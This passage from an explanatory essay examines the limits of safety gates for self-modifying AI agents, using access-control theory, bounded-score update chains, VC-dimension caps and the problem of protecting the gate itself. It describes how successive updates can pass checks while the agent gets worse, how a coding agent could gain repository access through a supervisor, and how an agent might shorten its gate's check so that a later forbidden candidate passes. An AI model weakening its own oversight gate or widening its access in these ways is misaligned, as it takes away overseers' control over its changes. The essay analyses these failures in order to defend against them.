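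The gate must also cover every input and every response that the agent might get from its environment. If an agent takes 20 actions and each can have ten different results, there are 10²⁰ possible histories. At a billion histories a second, checking them all would take about 3,200 years. Moser and colleagues prove that exhaustive checking still works in principle for agents that interact with an environment, provided that the number of actions, results and steps is finite and that each step has a time limit. (They also need exact probabilities and rewards to calculate an expected score. An allowlist check doesn't need these, because a forbidden act counts however unlikely it is.)

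Franco and Gershenson (2026) conclude in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that, in general, no algorithm can predict whether a language model coupled to a general-purpose computer will run a program equivalent to some dangerous one. If the agent's context, numerical values and running time are all bounded, an algorithm can decide the question, but the problem is PSPACE-complete even when the agent's full description is known. It is therefore as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

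### Two results from access control

Researchers in computer security found the same contrast in the 1970s when they asked whether a user could ever obtain a permission that the owner of a file never meant to give. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell contains the rights that the subject has to the object. (Subjects are objects too, so they can have rights to one another.)

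A system's designer writes a set of commands that change this table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, can enter or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give another user the right to read it. A right "leaks" if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't contain it before. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a given right can leak.

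The proof makes the table simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject has to itself. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The machine's current state is another right, held by the subject at the machine's position. Commands reproduce the machine's moves by removing some of these rights and adding others. When the machine reaches the end of the tape, a command creates another subject. The right that represents the final state appears exactly when the machine finishes, so an algorithm for detecting leaks would also determine whether any given program finishes.

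Harrison and colleagues then looked for restrictions that help. If each command may carry out only one operation, an algorithm can decide whether a right leaks. No command can then create a subject and give it rights at the same time, so the extra subjects are of no use. They showed that the shortest route to a leak needs at most

g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1

commands before the one that leaks the right, where g is the number of kinds of right, s the number of subjects, and o the number of objects, including subjects. With three kinds of right, two subjects and four objects, that is 46. But this restriction is too severe for most real systems, since even creating a file usually requires a second operation to record who owns it.

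Forbidding the creation of new subjects and objects also makes the question decidable, because the table then has only finitely many possible contents, but it is still PSPACE-complete. A table with ten subjects, 100 objects and four kinds of right has 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible contents.

The take-grant model, which researchers developed in response, makes a different restriction. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes its four rules, which are the same in every system:

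- Take: a subject with the "take" right to something may acquire any right that it has.
- Grant: a subject with the "grant" right to something may give it any right that the subject has.
- Create: a subject may create a new subject or object and have any rights to it.
- Remove: a subject may give up its own rights.

The model is simple because its designer can't write new commands. The proof by Harrison and colleagues requires commands written to match a particular machine's moves, and the model's four fixed rules can't be adapted in this way. The simplicity doesn't come from a limit on size, since subjects can create as many new things as they like.

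Under these rules, in a system that contains only subjects, subject p can obtain a right to subject q if some subject already has that right and a chain of take and grant rights, pointing in either direction, connects p to that holder. An algorithm can check this in time proportional to the number of subjects plus the number of connections between them. If the system also contains passive objects, the conditions are longer, but checking them still takes time proportional to the size of the system.

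The direction of the connections matters less than one might expect. Suppose a supervisor agent can read a private repository and has the take right to the coding agent, while the coding agent has no rights to the supervisor. The coding agent can still obtain access to the repository:

1. The coding agent creates a folder and has the take and grant rights to it.
2. The supervisor takes the grant right to the folder from the coding agent.
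3. The supervisor grants the folder the right to read the repository.
4. The coding agent takes that right from the folder.

This requires the supervisor's cooperation, and the test assumes that everyone cooperates. Snyder also gives a test for theft, in which nobody who starts with the right ever grants it. In the example, theft is impossible because nobody has the take right to the supervisor. A developer who can't predict how the supervisor will respond to messages should use the test that assumes cooperation, because it is more cautious.

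Later work showed that a system can be less rigid than take-grant and still have an efficient test. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara dispute the claim, which they call a myth, that the safety question is undecidable for any system in which owners decide who gets access. Their algorithm for one such scheme runs in time that grows with the cube of the input size.

Harrison and colleagues didn't want their result to discourage anyone from verifying operating systems, and they compared it to a problem with programming languages. No algorithm can determine, for every possible grammar, whether some sentence has two readings. Language designers avoid this problem by choosing grammars of a type that a program can check. A developer can do the same with an agent's permissions by fixing the rules for passing them on and letting the agent change only who holds what.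 If the agent can also write new rules, the developer faces the general problem again. This method doesn't work for competence, which doesn't spread by rules of this kind.

### Updates that pass every check and make the agent worse

A guarantee about each update doesn't necessarily hold for a series of updates. Moser and colleagues prove this with a chain of programs that attempt n = 2k tasks. A program's true score is the number of tasks it eventually solves, and its bounded score is the number it solves within T steps. The gate accepts an update if the bounded score rises.

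Number the tasks from 0 to n − 1. Program pᵢ solves the first i tasks immediately, waits for T + 1 steps before solving the middle ones, and fails the last i. For k = 3 there are six tasks:

| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

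Each update makes one slow task fast and ruins another slow one. The gate measures only the gain, so it accepts all three updates. In general, k updates raise the bounded score from 0 to k and lower the true score from 2k to k. No program in the chain refers to the gate or is designed to deceive it.

Here the gate measures its score perfectly, but the score leaves out what happens after T steps. In gradual drift, by contrast, each change in the measured score is too small to detect. An allowlist has the same problem as the score. Suppose each update adds one forbidden effect that the agent can produce only after more than T steps. The gate would find D empty every time, and after ten updates the agent could produce ten forbidden effects.

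Moser and colleagues suggest using a small budget for each update and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger one. If T is 1,000 steps, the slow tasks in the example take a little over 1,000. A check with 2,000 steps would give p₀ a score of 6 and p₃ a score of 3, so the loss would be obvious. The developer needs to keep p₀ to compare the scores and to restore it. If the large check takes ten times as much computation as the small one and runs after every tenth update, it doubles the total computation spent on checking.

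The larger check is also limited, so the same chain built with longer delays could get past it. It may also find a problem only after the agent has run with it for several updates. Moser and colleagues don't know how fast the true score could fall if an agent adapted its proposals to the schedule of checks. Choosing the times and budgets of the large checks at random would make adapting harder.

Occasional wrong decisions also add up. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers a gate that receives an endless series of proposals. The probabilities of accepting an unsafe candidate must have a finite sum, so the gate has to keep getting stricter. But the probabilities of accepting a good candidate should have an infinite sum, or the agent will eventually stop improving. The paper proves that under certain conditions no gate can meet both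 requirements, and describes other cases in which a gate can.

Making a gate stricter blocks more unsafe modifications, but it also blocks more safe ones. Suppose the gate gives each candidate a safety score, and scores follow a bell curve for both safe and unsafe candidates, with safe ones averaging one standard deviation higher. If the gate accepts 1% of unsafe candidates, it accepts about 9% of safe ones. If it accepts only 0.01% of unsafe candidates, it accepts about 0.3% of safe ones. A test that separates the two groups better would help far more than a stricter threshold.

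*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* lists as an open problem which safety properties a developer can preserve through a long series of different updates. It also raises the question of when a failure is gone and when the current tests have merely stopped finding it.

### A cap on capacity

Some guarantees do hold across a series of updates. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) propose one in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that concerns overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. The guarantee limits what kinds of model the agent may turn itself into.

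Their limit applies to capacity, which they measure by the VC dimension. For a family of models that sorts points into two classes, this is the size of the largest set of points that the family can classify in every possible way. For example, rules that accept every number above some cutoff can accept or reject any single number, but they can't accept the smaller of two numbers and reject the larger, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules that use the sign of a polynomial of degree d instead have a VC dimension of d + 1. A family with high capacity can fit almost any set of examples, including pure noise, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model will do well on new examples.

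A self-modifying agent can change the family of models it chooses from as well as the model. If it keeps raising the polynomial's degree because each increase improves the fit, the capacity has no limit. Wang and colleagues prove that learning from examples comes with a general guarantee exactly when the set of all models the agent could reach through its own modifications has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each family separately is not enough, because a family with only one model has a VC dimension of 0, but a series of such families can together contain every possible model.

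One proposed gate accepts a self-modification only if it meets two conditions. The new family of models must lie within a larger family that the developer fixed in advance and whose VC dimension is at most K. The error on a validation set that the agent doesn't train on must also fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely difference between validation error and true error for any model in the fixed family, and τ is the real improvement that the developer requires. The factor of 2 is necessary because the validation error could be too high by ε for the old model and too low by ε for the new one.

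Ignoring a constant factor, ε is about

√((K + log(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If K is 97, δ is 5% and n is 10,000, ε is about 0.1. With τ at 0.02, the measured error must fall by 22 percentage points before the gate accepts an update. The true error then falls by at least two points each time. If the present error is 30% and the best model in the fixed family has an error of 10%, the gate can accept at most ten updates.

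This avoids the decline in Moser and colleagues' chain because error on the validation set is close to the true error for every model in the fixed family at once. The guarantee therefore covers any number of accepted updates, provided that new examples come from the same source as the validation set. An agent doesn't meet this condition if its tasks change or it faces an attacker. The method is also hard to apply to large language models, because the VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with the number of weights. With a K of ten billion, the developer would need far more than ten billion validation examples.

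Capacity is also different from capability. A family whose only model always outputs a working attack on a particular server has a VC dimension of 0, and a family whose models only sort email can have a very large one. A cap on capacity helps ensure that an update that looks like an improvement is one, but the agent could still improve at something forbidden, because the fixed family may already contain a model with that ability. A gate for new capabilities would still need to compare D with the allowlist.

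### Protecting the gate

All these guarantees assume that the gate stays the same. Suppose a gate runs each candidate for 1,000 steps, and the agent proposes reducing this to one step to speed up reviews. The agent's tools, weights and permissions don't change, so D is empty and the gate accepts the proposal. The next candidate can do something forbidden on its second step and still pass.

Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that chooses whatever increases its utility may have reason to weaken a gate that blocks useful updates, so an agent doesn't have to be malicious to propose such a change. They suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside the agent, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the limit it enforces. They acknowledge that the last option leads to a regress, because something has to check the changes to the gate, and the agent might change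 that as well.

Proofs don't easily end the regress. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent proof system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A gate that accepts only successors it can prove sound may therefore have to refuse even a successor that relies on the same proof system. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. Moser and colleagues cite work on conditions under which an agent could get around it.

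A developer can avoid the problem for some changes by letting the agent add tests but not remove any. The new gate then can't accept any candidate that the old one would have refused. It may reject more good candidates, so a person should decide when to remove a test that has become unnecessary.
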